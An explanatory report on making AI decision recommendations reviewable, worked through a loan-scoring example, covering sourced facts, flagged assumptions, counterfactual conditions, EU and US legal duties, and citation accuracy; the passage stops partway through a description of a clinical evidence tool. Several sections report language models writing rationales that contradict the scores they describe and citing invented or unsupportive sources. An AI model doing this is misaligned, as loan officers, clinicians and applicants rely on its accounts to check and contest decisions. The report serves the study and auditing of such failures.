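# Explaining AI decision recommendations with sources, flagged assumptions and counterfactual conditions

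## What an explained recommendation contains

Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use AI systems to recommend decisions about people. A recommendation is a system's proposed decision on a case, which a human reviewer may accept, change or reject. A recommendation alone gives the reviewer very little basis for choosing. An explanation can add the facts behind the recommendation and their sources, the assumptions nobody has checked, and the changes to the case that would have led to a different recommendation.

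Take a bank that scores loan applicants with the rule

s = −1 + 0.8(I/10) − 0.6(D/10) − 0.5L

where I is annual income in thousands of pounds, D is debt payments as a percentage of income, and L is the number of late payments in the last two years. The system recommends approval when s is at least 0. One applicant earns £40,000, pays £18,000 a year on existing debts (so D is 45) and has paid late twice. Income adds 3.2 points, the debts take off 2.7 and the late payments take off 1. With the constant of −1 the score comes to −1.5, and the system recommends refusal.

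Real credit models are much harder to follow than this one, which is simple enough that anyone can check an explanation against the rule by hand.

The loan officer, who is the reviewer in this case, does not work from the formula. A language model receives the file and the score and writes a memo, which might read:

> The system recommends refusing the application. The applicant earns £40,000 a year (payslips, January to March) and has made two late payments in two years (credit file). Debt payments come to £18,000 a year (credit file), or 45% of income. We assumed the applicant has no other income. If debt payments had been £8,000 a year and everything else the same, the system would have recommended approval.

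The income and the late payments are sourced facts, which are factual claims tied to a document or record that the reviewer can open. A sourced claim can still be wrong, since the payslips may be out of date or the applicant may be disputing one of the late payments. But the officer can check in a minute whether the payslips show £40,000.

"No other income" is an unverified assumption, meaning a claim that the recommendation depends on but that no available source establishes. Payslips show what one employer paid, not whether the applicant had other income. The assumption matters because the rule uses income twice, directly and in the debt percentage. If the applicant also collected £12,000 a year in rent, and the bank counted it, the same rule would recommend approval.

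The memo's last sentence gives a counterfactual condition, a stated change to the case that would change the recommendation. A list of the most important facts does not provide this. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) illustrates the difference with an imagined credit refusal in which the two most important inputs were annual income and loan amount. That ranking does not show whether changing one of them would have been enough, whether both would have had to change, or whether even changing both would have fallen short. In the bank's case, the two late payments plainly hurt the applicant, but a spotless payment record alone would not have turned the refusal into an approval.

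### Where the three parts come from

People in different fields worked these parts out for different purposes. The counterfactual condition became popular mainly through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's 2017 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example also explained a loan decision: the bank refused because the applicant's income was £30,000, and it would have offered the money at £45,000. They wanted the person a decision is about to be able to understand it, contest it, or do something to get a better one next time. They argued that none of this requires explaining the system's internal workings, which would be difficult even for the small neural network they built as a demonstration, with its 941 adjustable weights. Their method searched for the input closest to the original that would produce the desired score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trace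 the idea to earlier work by Martens and Provost in 2014, which explained how a program had classified a document by finding the words whose removal would change the classification.

The idea of including sourced facts comes from research on citation in language models. Many systems now retrieve relevant documents and have the model write from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text with traceable evidence, 96 of them from 2024. They point out that retrieval alone does not produce references, so a developer has to add a mechanism for that. A bank that gives its language model the payslips will therefore not necessarily get a memo that cites them. They also note that a reference directly after each claim lets readers check the text claim by claim, which a list of documents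 at the end does not.

Intelligence analysts habitually declare their assumptions. In the United States, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires them to distinguish assumptions from the underlying information.

### Counterfactuals about the system and about the case

The memo's counterfactual condition is a claim about which input would have made the bank's system give a different output. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim about the loan itself, namely which fact, if true, would make a different decision the right one.

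When a score is well designed, a change that raises it will often also improve the applicant's ability to repay. Lower debt payments, for example, raise s and leave the applicant with more money to repay the new loan. But suppose the bank's designers had added 1.6 points for anyone with a Capricorn birthday. (Wachter and colleagues also use Capricorn as their example of a groundless reason for trusting someone.) Our applicant was born in August. The sentence "if the applicant had been born on 5 January, the system would have recommended approval" would then be true, because the score would have been 0.1. It would still be worthless as a claim about the case, because changing someone's birthday does nothing for their ability to repay.

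Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their counterfactuals describe the relationships a system relies on, which need not hold in reality. In one example, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data they knew would lead to bias against black students. For one black student who scored 28 on the exam, the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. This correctly describes the network's behaviour, but readers should not take it as an account of what the student needed to do well.

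A fact can also matter to the decision without affecting the score. Suppose a wealthy relative has guaranteed the whole loan. That may well make approval the right decision, but the bank's rule has no input for guarantors, so the score stays at −1.5 and no search through the system's inputs will find the guarantee.

Much of the literature on this point concerns advice to affected people, where the confusion has practical consequences. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. Taking cough drops may change the prediction for a visitor, but not whether the visitor is infected. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give a lending example: an applicant who opens dummy credit card accounts raises their credit score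 but not their ability to repay. As applicants follow such advice, the score tends to predict repayment less well, and once the lender retrains the model, the trick may stop working.

The two kinds of counterfactual need different evidence. To check one about the system, someone changes the input, runs the system again and reads the output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that this is unusual, since in most arguments about causes nobody can observe the alternative directly, and that the test establishes nothing about causes outside the computer. To check a counterfactual about the case, one needs to know what actually makes borrowers repay, and König and colleagues can give guarantees about real improvement only by assuming that sort of causal knowledge from the start. If a memo says "with debt payments of £8,000 the loan would be sound", the bank can rerun the system to establish that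 it would have recommended approval, but this doesn't establish that the loan would be sound. A language model can replace the first claim with the second by changing a verb.

Counterfactuals about the system are important too. König and colleagues distinguish advice to applicants from explanations that help people contest a decision, and argue that explanations of the second kind must reflect the model's rationale. This seems right. If the bank did award points for star signs, the sentence about 5 January would be the most valuable one in the memo.

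### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most loan officers would also find that sentence absurd. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output, and plausible when people find it convincing. This distinction applies to all three parts of the explanation. Under the Capricorn rule, the sentence about the birthday is faithful but implausible. Under the original rule, a memo that attributed the refusal to the applicant's short time in the current job would be plausible, since many lenders care about job tenure, but unfaithful, because the rule has no input for it.

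Jacovi and Goldberg think that even a careful officer could not tell from reading an explanation whether it matches how the model worked, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Readers can judge only whether it is plausible. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as dependent on the user's knowledge and biases, so an officer who has watched many late payers default will readily find a memo about late payments plausible.

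An explanation that helps people decide may not reflect how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

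The worry is greater when a language model writes the explanation, because such models write fluently whether or not the content is right. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and computed attributions, which are numbers that estimate how far each input raised or lowered the score. They then gave the leading attributions to a language model and instructed it to write a short rationale. In one case they audited, the model described three of the four leading factors as raising the applicant's risk when, according to the attributions, they lowered it.

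This is one case, from a very small model of 2.7 billion parameters, and stronger models can do better. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a refusal letter that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in another public credit dataset. The letter gives the length of the loan as the main reason for refusal and the checking account balance as the second, and mentions that the applicant's credit history counted in their favour. It matched the attributions Claude received in every value, direction and rank that the study checked. Two single examples can't show how often memos go wrong, but they are enough to show that a bank should check the text its own model produces. Pratama and Tseng draw much the same lesson, having found that careful instructions to the model did not prevent the error.

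Both examples measure whether the prose matches the attributions, but attributions are estimates. When Pratama and Tseng applied two standard attribution methods to their system, the methods largely agreed on which inputs mattered but disagreed on their order. A memo could therefore report one method's numbers accurately and still misdescribe the score. The bank in our example does not have this problem because its rule is a plain sum, so each term is that input's contribution.

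The bank would not avoid this problem by letting a language model do the scoring as well. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, had three models of seven to nine billion parameters estimate the chance that borrowers would repay, and asked the same models whether each input would count for or against the borrower. The answers often failed to match the attributions measured from the models' own estimates. These models are small by current standards, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to larger ones. But using an explicit rule for the score and a language model for the prose, as the bank does, has a clear advantage, because the prose can be checked against the rule. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) similarly favours using language models in credit risk to describe auditable attributions rather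 than to produce explanations of their own.

### Relying on a recommendation too much or too little

Explanations matter to the reviewer because recommendations are sometimes wrong. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) distinguishes overreliance, which is accepting wrong recommendations, from underreliance, which is rejecting right ones. If the applicant does collect £12,000 in rent and would comfortably repay, an officer who accepts the recommended refusal has overrelied. If there is no rent and the loan would end in default, an officer who approves the loan because the memo is badly written has underrelied.

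Miller observes that the reviewer is judging both the world and the tool at once. A faithful explanation helps the reviewer judge the tool but may not help at all in judging the world. For example, the memo can describe the bank's rule accurately even though the rule uses an income figure that leaves out the rent. The flagged assumption gives the officer a chance to catch this omission, because it prompts a question to the applicant that studying the formula would not suggest.

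Counting how often officers agree with the system therefore also can't distinguish good reliance from bad. An officer can avoid underreliance by accepting every recommendation, or overreliance by rejecting every one. Agreement has to be measured separately for right and wrong recommendations. This is difficult with loans because a bank that refuses an applicant doesn't see whether they would have repaid.

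## Deciding what the explanation must show, and to whom

The language model wrote its memo for the loan officer, who reads it before deciding. The applicant hears from the bank after the decision and can use an explanation in different ways than the officer can. Whoever designs an explanation first needs to decide who will read it and what that reader can do next, and then check what the law requires the bank to provide.

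### The same refusal for the officer and for the applicant

The officer needs grounds for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. The sources let the officer check the facts, and the assumption about other income suggests a question to ask. The counterfactual condition shows how far the case is from approval. Debt payments would have to fall by more than half, so correcting a £500 overstatement in the credit file would not be enough, and the officer does not need to pursue it.

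MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77% of a panel of AI experts rejected the idea that a competent reviewer makes explanations less necessary. That is a count of opinions, but one panellist, Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere, gave a good argument for the majority view. When a reviewer disagrees with a system and there is no explanation, the reviewer has only intuition to set against the system's output, and neither can learn from the other.

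The applicant does not accept or reject the recommendation, but can contest the decision or take steps towards a better outcome next time. Researchers call the second option recourse.

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know which facts the bank relied on and whether correcting a mistake would make a difference. Suppose both late payments are errors in the credit file. Removing them raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, but the system still recommends refusal. Suppose the file also lists a loan, with payments of £10,000 a year, that the applicant has already repaid. Removing that loan alone changes the recommendation to approval, so an applicant who can pursue only one dispute should dispute the loan.

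Recourse works differently because the applicant's record can change over time. The rule counts late payments only from the last two years. If the applicant pays on time from now on, both late payments will drop out of the count, and debt payments will then need to fall only to about £14,600 a year, not to £8,000. This helps someone planning to apply again, but it doesn't show that today's refusal was a mistake.

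A letter to the applicant might therefore read:

> We refused your application mainly because your debt payments (£18,000 a year, from your credit file) are high for your income (£40,000, from your payslips). Your credit file also shows two late payments. We assumed you have no other income. If you do, please send us evidence. If your debt payments are actually £8,000 a year or less, our system would have recommended approval. If you apply again once the late payments are more than two years old, debt payments of £14,600 a year would be low enough, provided your income and our scoring rule stay the same.

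The assumption is more useful in this letter than in the memo, because the applicant knows whether there is any other income and the officer can only guess.

The letter's final proviso also matters, because a bank that changes its rule in the spring needs to keep the old version to answer a complaint about the refusal, and to use the new version to advise on a fresh application. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, writes that most American health insurers can produce a log entry showing that somebody looked at a denial, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation as they stood that day. She gives no figures, and the article comes from a company, CureIS Healthcare, with a commercial interest in the subject.

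Recourse advice should also leave out things the applicant cannot change, such as date of birth, but an explanation for contesting a decision must include them.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The legal duties differ from place to place, so suppose that the same bank lends under each of the laws below.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When it allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

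A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The assessment behind the refusal was evidently unfavourable, but according to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information the company gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing.

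An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores it had produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the company had used. The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual condition.

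The sentence about debt payments of £8,000 may well meet the duty, and is probably more likely to do so than the bank's formula. But the Court said only that a national court *could* find such information sufficient. It did not make counterfactual conditions compulsory, or explain how a company should choose which variation to report. The bank could truthfully write that the applicant would have succeeded with an income of £100,000, but the applicant would learn very little from this about the minimum income needed. A court interested in the "extent" of the variation might well reject it.

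The words "actually applied" require an explanation that is faithful, in the previous section's sense, and not merely plausible. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, the company had to explain how it reached the real one. A bank that lets a language model write its letters takes on a legal risk, because a fluent letter blaming the applicant's short time in the job would fail this test.

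Other parts of Article 15 cover the facts and their sources. The Court based the right to check the accuracy of one's data on the general right of access to it, not on the right to an explanation. Article 15 also entitles people to any available information about the source of data that an organisation did not collect from them. The applicant can therefore find out that the late payments came from a credit file, and then dispute them.

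Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR rules out a provision like Austria's, which excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

For our applicant, the larger obstacle is the word "solely" in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, since a loan officer makes the decision. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, describes the common view that the rule did not apply if a person's involvement ensured individual review, even if that person trusted the system too much. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in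 its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender's choice depends heavily on it. It is less clear whether this holding covers a score that a bank calculates for its own officer.

The more carefully the officer examines the case, the weaker the applicant's claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), but the applicant cannot see how careful the officer was.

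### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act largely closes this gap on paper. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring system is both.

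Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. A guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that these instructions should also contain what the deployer needs to explain decisions to the people affected. If the bank bought its scoring system, the vendor would have to give the bank enough information to write the applicant's letter, but would not have to answer the applicant.

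Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that these people must be able to decide when not to use the system.

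None of this requires a three-part memo. A counterfactual condition would help the officer interpret a score of −1.5, and a flagged assumption would give the officer a reason not to rely on it blindly. But the provider might also comply in other ways, such as by supplying good training material. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person affected by a decision can require the deployer to explain, clearly and meaningfully, what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions that the deployer based on a high-risk system's output, that have legal or similarly significant effects, and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other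 EU law does not already provide it.

Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must reach further than the GDPR, since otherwise the legislature would have added nothing. They read it as covering any use of a system that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the outcome. They also argue that a deployer cannot avoid the duty by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for some minor purpose. The accompanying recital is narrower and refers to decisions that rest predominantly on the output. Our applicant has a good case under either reading, because the officer had little information besides the score and the memo about it.

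Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, but the memo covers only the recommendation. Suppose the officer learned about the rent, recalculated the score at just above zero, and refused anyway because the tenant was about to leave. The memo's counterfactual condition would still describe the system correctly, but a letter that repeated it would not explain the refusal. The bank also needs a record of the officer's own reasons.

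The EU amended the Act this summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU product legislation. The legislators postponed them partly because of delays in preparing the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. National Law Review names credit assessment among the uses that now have until December 2027.

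The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the article applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this date is unchanged. On its face, the applicant already has a right to an explanation, although the officer's right to a system that someone can properly oversee will not apply for more than a year.

Another amendment means that people may not be able to rely on Article 86 yet. If a high-risk system enters service before the postponed rules apply (December 2027 for credit scoring), the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly from that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the amendment prevents someone whom a private bank refuses credit this autumn from relying on Article 86, even though the article formally applies. A court might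 read the two provisions differently, since this reading gives Article 86 almost no effect for sixteen months.

Wendehorst and Dorffner stress the link between Article 86 and the deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell people when it uses a high-risk system on them. Article 26 is among the postponed provisions, so applicants may not be told about the system, and those who don't know about it are unlikely to ask what role it played.

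### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

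Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that relies on a scoring system must give reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. This is again a requirement of faithfulness. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In our case, "debt payments in relation to income" and "late payments" would probably be enough.

This is much less than the applicant needs. The notice contains no figures and no counterfactual condition, so someone who reads "late payments" may make every payment on time for two years and then learn that the score has risen only to −0.5.

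The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, has issued two circulars on algorithms. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use an algorithm too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form when the real reason is something else. The circulars only interpret the law. A lender's obligation comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing a circular would not remove it.

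### Recommendations to doctors and health insurers

The American rule closest to this report's idea of a reviewer is in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient.

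This is a condition for an exemption, not a general duty to explain. A company whose software fails the test may still sell it if the software meets any device requirements that apply. Still, the test describes the reviewer's needs better than the European provisions do, because its criterion is whether the professional could reach a judgment without relying on the system.

In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued nonbinding guidance on how developers might meet the statutory condition of independent review. It recommended a plain-language account of the software's logic and data, together with relevant information about the patient. It also recommended showing what is known and unknown in the case, such as missing or corrupted inputs, which comes close to flagging unverified assumptions. The agency thought that software for urgent decisions would not meet the condition, because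 a clinician would have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and took a more relaxed view of software that offers a single recommendation, but the statutory condition still applies.

Arizona regulates the human decision directly. According to Knight, House Bill 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually before a health insurer denies a claim or prior authorisation request as not medically necessary. The director must form their own medical opinion and cannot rely solely on someone else's recommendation. The insurer may still use software to gather data, apply rules and recommend an outcome.

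A good explanation cannot satisfy such a rule by itself. If the bank's officer had a similar duty, signing the memo unread would breach it even if the memo cited every document correctly. The rule protects patients from wrong denials but, as Knight describes it, does not require the same review of approvals.

### From duty to content

| Duty | Who must provide what, and to whom | What would help to meet it |
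|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation making an automated decision: the logic actually applied and the personal data, to the affected person | Sourced facts and a faithful account of their use; a counterfactual condition may suffice for the logic |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 for credit) | Provider: instructions and interpretable output, to the deployer | Enough detail about the system for the deployer to produce all three parts |
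| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 for credit) | Provider: a system that people can oversee, to the deployer's reviewers | Any of the three parts, or other aids to interpretation |
| AI Act, Article 86 (formally from August 2026) | Deployer: the system's role and the decision's main elements, to the affected person | Sourced facts, plus the reviewer's own reasons |
| US credit refusals | Lender: specific principal reasons, to the applicant | The factors that actually counted, without figures |
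| US clinical software exemption | Developer: a reviewable basis for recommendations, to the clinician | Sourced facts and the system's logic; FDA guidance adds unknowns |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director: individual review and independent judgment before a denial | No explanation is enough by itself |

None of these laws expressly requires a list of unverified assumptions. None requires a counterfactual condition either, whether that is the smallest change that would have altered the result or a change the affected person could realistically make. They also leave open whether such a condition describes the system or the case. A bank could comply with every rule on explanations in the table without telling the applicant that it had assumed they had no other income.

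## Attaching sources to the facts

Most figures in the bank's memo have a document's name after them, such as "(credit file)". The loan officer can tell from the name which document to open, but not where to look in it or whether anyone checked the sentence against it before sending the memo. To source the facts properly, the bank has to split the memo into single claims, find a passage for each claim, check whether the passage supports it, show the officer the passage and its location, and store the version of the document it used.

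### From a sentence to a sourced fact

The first step is to split sentences into individual claims, because one sentence often contains several. "The applicant earns £40,000 a year and has made two late payments in two years" contains two, and the officer may need to accept one and dispute the other. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, checked whole sentences instead. They acknowledged that a sentence can contain several claims and that readers can't always tell which of them a citation covers.

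Each claim also has to make sense on its own. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about penguins in which a citation follows the single word "tallest", when the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world. Similarly, "two late payments" has to become "the applicant made two late payments in the two years before applying" before anyone can compare it with dated entries in a file.

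Liu and colleagues think that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even an obvious one, because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. No document in the applicant's file can support the memo's last sentence, which describes what the system would have recommended if debt payments had been £8,000. The bank should instead attach a record of the run in which it changed the figure and got an approval.

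Next, the system searches for a passage. Keyword search looks for the same words, while search by meaning converts each text into a list of numbers and looks for lists that are close together. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) compared the two on 28 questions about a lending policy. Keyword search ranked the right section first for 20 questions and search by meaning for 26, but both ranked it in the top five every time. It therefore makes sense to fetch several passages, not just the first.

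Liu and colleagues tested for support by asking whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, ..." with the claim filled in. Either a person or a program that estimates whether one text implies another can judge this. If the three payslips each show £3,333, they support the claim that the applicant earned about £10,000 from January to March. They are not enough to support the figure of £40,000 a year, which also requires a multiplication that the memo can show and steady pay for the other nine months, an unverified assumption of the kind the next section covers.

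The officer should then see the passage beside the claim, for example "Credit file, page 3: payment due 4 May, received 29 May". Few readers open sources, as a later section reports, so showing the passage is more useful than linking to it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found that seven of the nine AI assistants they examined in July 2025 showed a preview when readers hovered over a reference.

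Finally, the bank stores a dated copy of what the system read, for the same reason it keeps old versions of its scoring rule. A credit file changes from month to month, and without the copy nobody handling a later complaint could tell whether the memo was wrong or the file had changed.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two numbers summarise how well a text cites its sources. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Suppose the bank's language model writes a longer memo with 10 claims and 12 citations:

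| Claims in the memo | Citations | Supporting citations | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims, each with one citation that supports it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One claim with two citations, either of which would be enough | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Late payments on a credit card and a car loan", citing one statement for each | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One claim with two irrelevant citations | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One claim with one irrelevant citation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
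| One claim with no citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total: 10 claims** | **12** | **9** | **7** |

Recall is 7/10, or 0.70, and precision is 9/12, or 0.75. Liu and colleagues also combine the two into a single score, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × 0.70 × 0.75 / (0.70 + 0.75), or about 0.72.

In the third row, the two statements support the whole claim only when taken together. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation towards precision only if the claim's citations jointly support all of it and none does so alone. Without this rule, a system would be penalised for combining information from two documents, which a reviewer often needs it to do.

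A system could raise its recall by citing the entire file after every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply because most of those citations would be irrelevant. A bank should therefore ask for both numbers. Both treat every claim as equally important, so a memo with an unsupported job title gets the same recall as one with an unsupported debt figure, although only the debt figure could change the recommendation. They also don't measure whether the source is accurate, so a claim that matches a mistaken credit file counts as fully supported.

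### Invented sources and sources that do not support the claim

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. These figures are out of date because the products have changed a great deal since.

Later audits still found many errors. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems, and many statements had no support in the sources the systems listed. With a range this wide, an average would be of little use to a bank choosing one product.

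A source that doesn't support its claim can still exist, have a working link and come from a respected institution, so a reviewer can find the problem only by reading the passage. Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 references from the nine assistants on five qualities, each from 1 to 4. The Qwen model's references had the second-highest average for authority, at 3.22, but the lowest for relevance, at 2.03. One author did the scoring and settled it with the other, so small differences between assistants mean little. But the gap between Qwen's authority and relevance scores is large, and it suggests that a reviewer shouldn't take an impressive source as a sign that the citation is right.

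An invented source is easier to spot, since the reader can't open it, but real web pages also disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguished invented addresses from stale ones by looking up every dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed an address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

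The researchers tested ten models and agents on a set of research questions, with samples of 296 to 11,309 web addresses each. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses were dead, and between 3% and 13% were apparently invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of apparently invented addresses, 13.3%, when it ran as a deep research agent, compared with 4.8% when it did a simple search. The rate for OpenAI's deep research agent was only 3.5%, so long research does not have to produce more fabrication. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy.

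Rao and colleagues call their estimates of how many pages are invented conservative. That seems too confident, because their method counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. The counts of dead links do not have this problem.

Their second test covered 168,021 web addresses that three newer models gave when answering experts' questions in 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, Claude's rate was 4.0%. All three models are general assistants, so these figures don't measure the error rate of a product built for clinicians with its own library of guidelines, which might do much better.

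Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a tool for checking addresses and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. It also checked only whether a page existed, not whether it supported the claim.

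Checking that sources exist is easier still for the bank, because its language model should cite only documents in the applicant's file. A program can compare every reference with the list of those documents and reject any that isn't on it. The remaining errors will mainly be citations of real documents that do not support the claim.

These errors can arise long after a system has found the right document. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines deep research systems in which several AI agents pass information to one another. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, the paper traces 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the main agent, which coordinates the others. Most of those errors concerned citations. Repairs based on this diagnosis raised recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7. A sensible precaution for the bank is to attach the source passage to a claim when the system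 first extracts it and to keep the two together, so that the model writing the memo doesn't have to match them again from memory.

### One-sided evidence, and how SCEPTER handles it

A memo can have perfect recall and precision and still mislead the officer. Suppose it cites the two late payments correctly but omits the applicant's 22 on-time payments, recorded in the same file. Someone would have to search for evidence on the other side to discover the omission. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues often found this kind of one-sided selection in answers to debate questions. Deep research agents were less overconfident than other configurations but remained highly one-sided.

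*Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) presents SCEPTER, a system for clinicians that deliberately looks for contradictions. The clinician describes a patient in ordinary prose. A language model extracts the symptoms, medications and history, then proposes three hypotheses, one each about a cause, a treatment and an alternative diagnosis. For a student with anxiety and insomnia who drank five cups of coffee a day, the hypotheses were that caffeine was making the symptoms worse, that therapy for insomnia would help, and that the real problem was attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

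For each hypothesis, SCEPTER sends three queries to PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It ranks the papers by how closely they match the case, with a small bonus for recent ones, and the language model screens out plainly irrelevant ones. The model then breaks each remaining abstract into claims that each state a single relationship, such as "caffeine increases anxiety". Each claim has a link to its paper and labels for the type of relationship and the study design.

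Each claim receives scores from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the patient, the quality of its method and the amount of literature on its hypothesis. The study design limits the quality score. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, keeps its full score, while a randomised trial keeps 90% and an expert's opinion keeps 25%.

SCEPTER scores how similar each pair of claims is in wording, with 1 meaning identical. It merges pairs that score 0.8 or more as duplicates. Pairs that score between 0.5 and 0.8 are probably about the same topic, and SCEPTER flags them as contradictory if their relationship labels conflict, for example "increases" and "no effect". It passes all flagged contradictions to the language model, which must describe them in a section on contested evidence and suggest what might explain them, such as differences in the dose or the patients studied.

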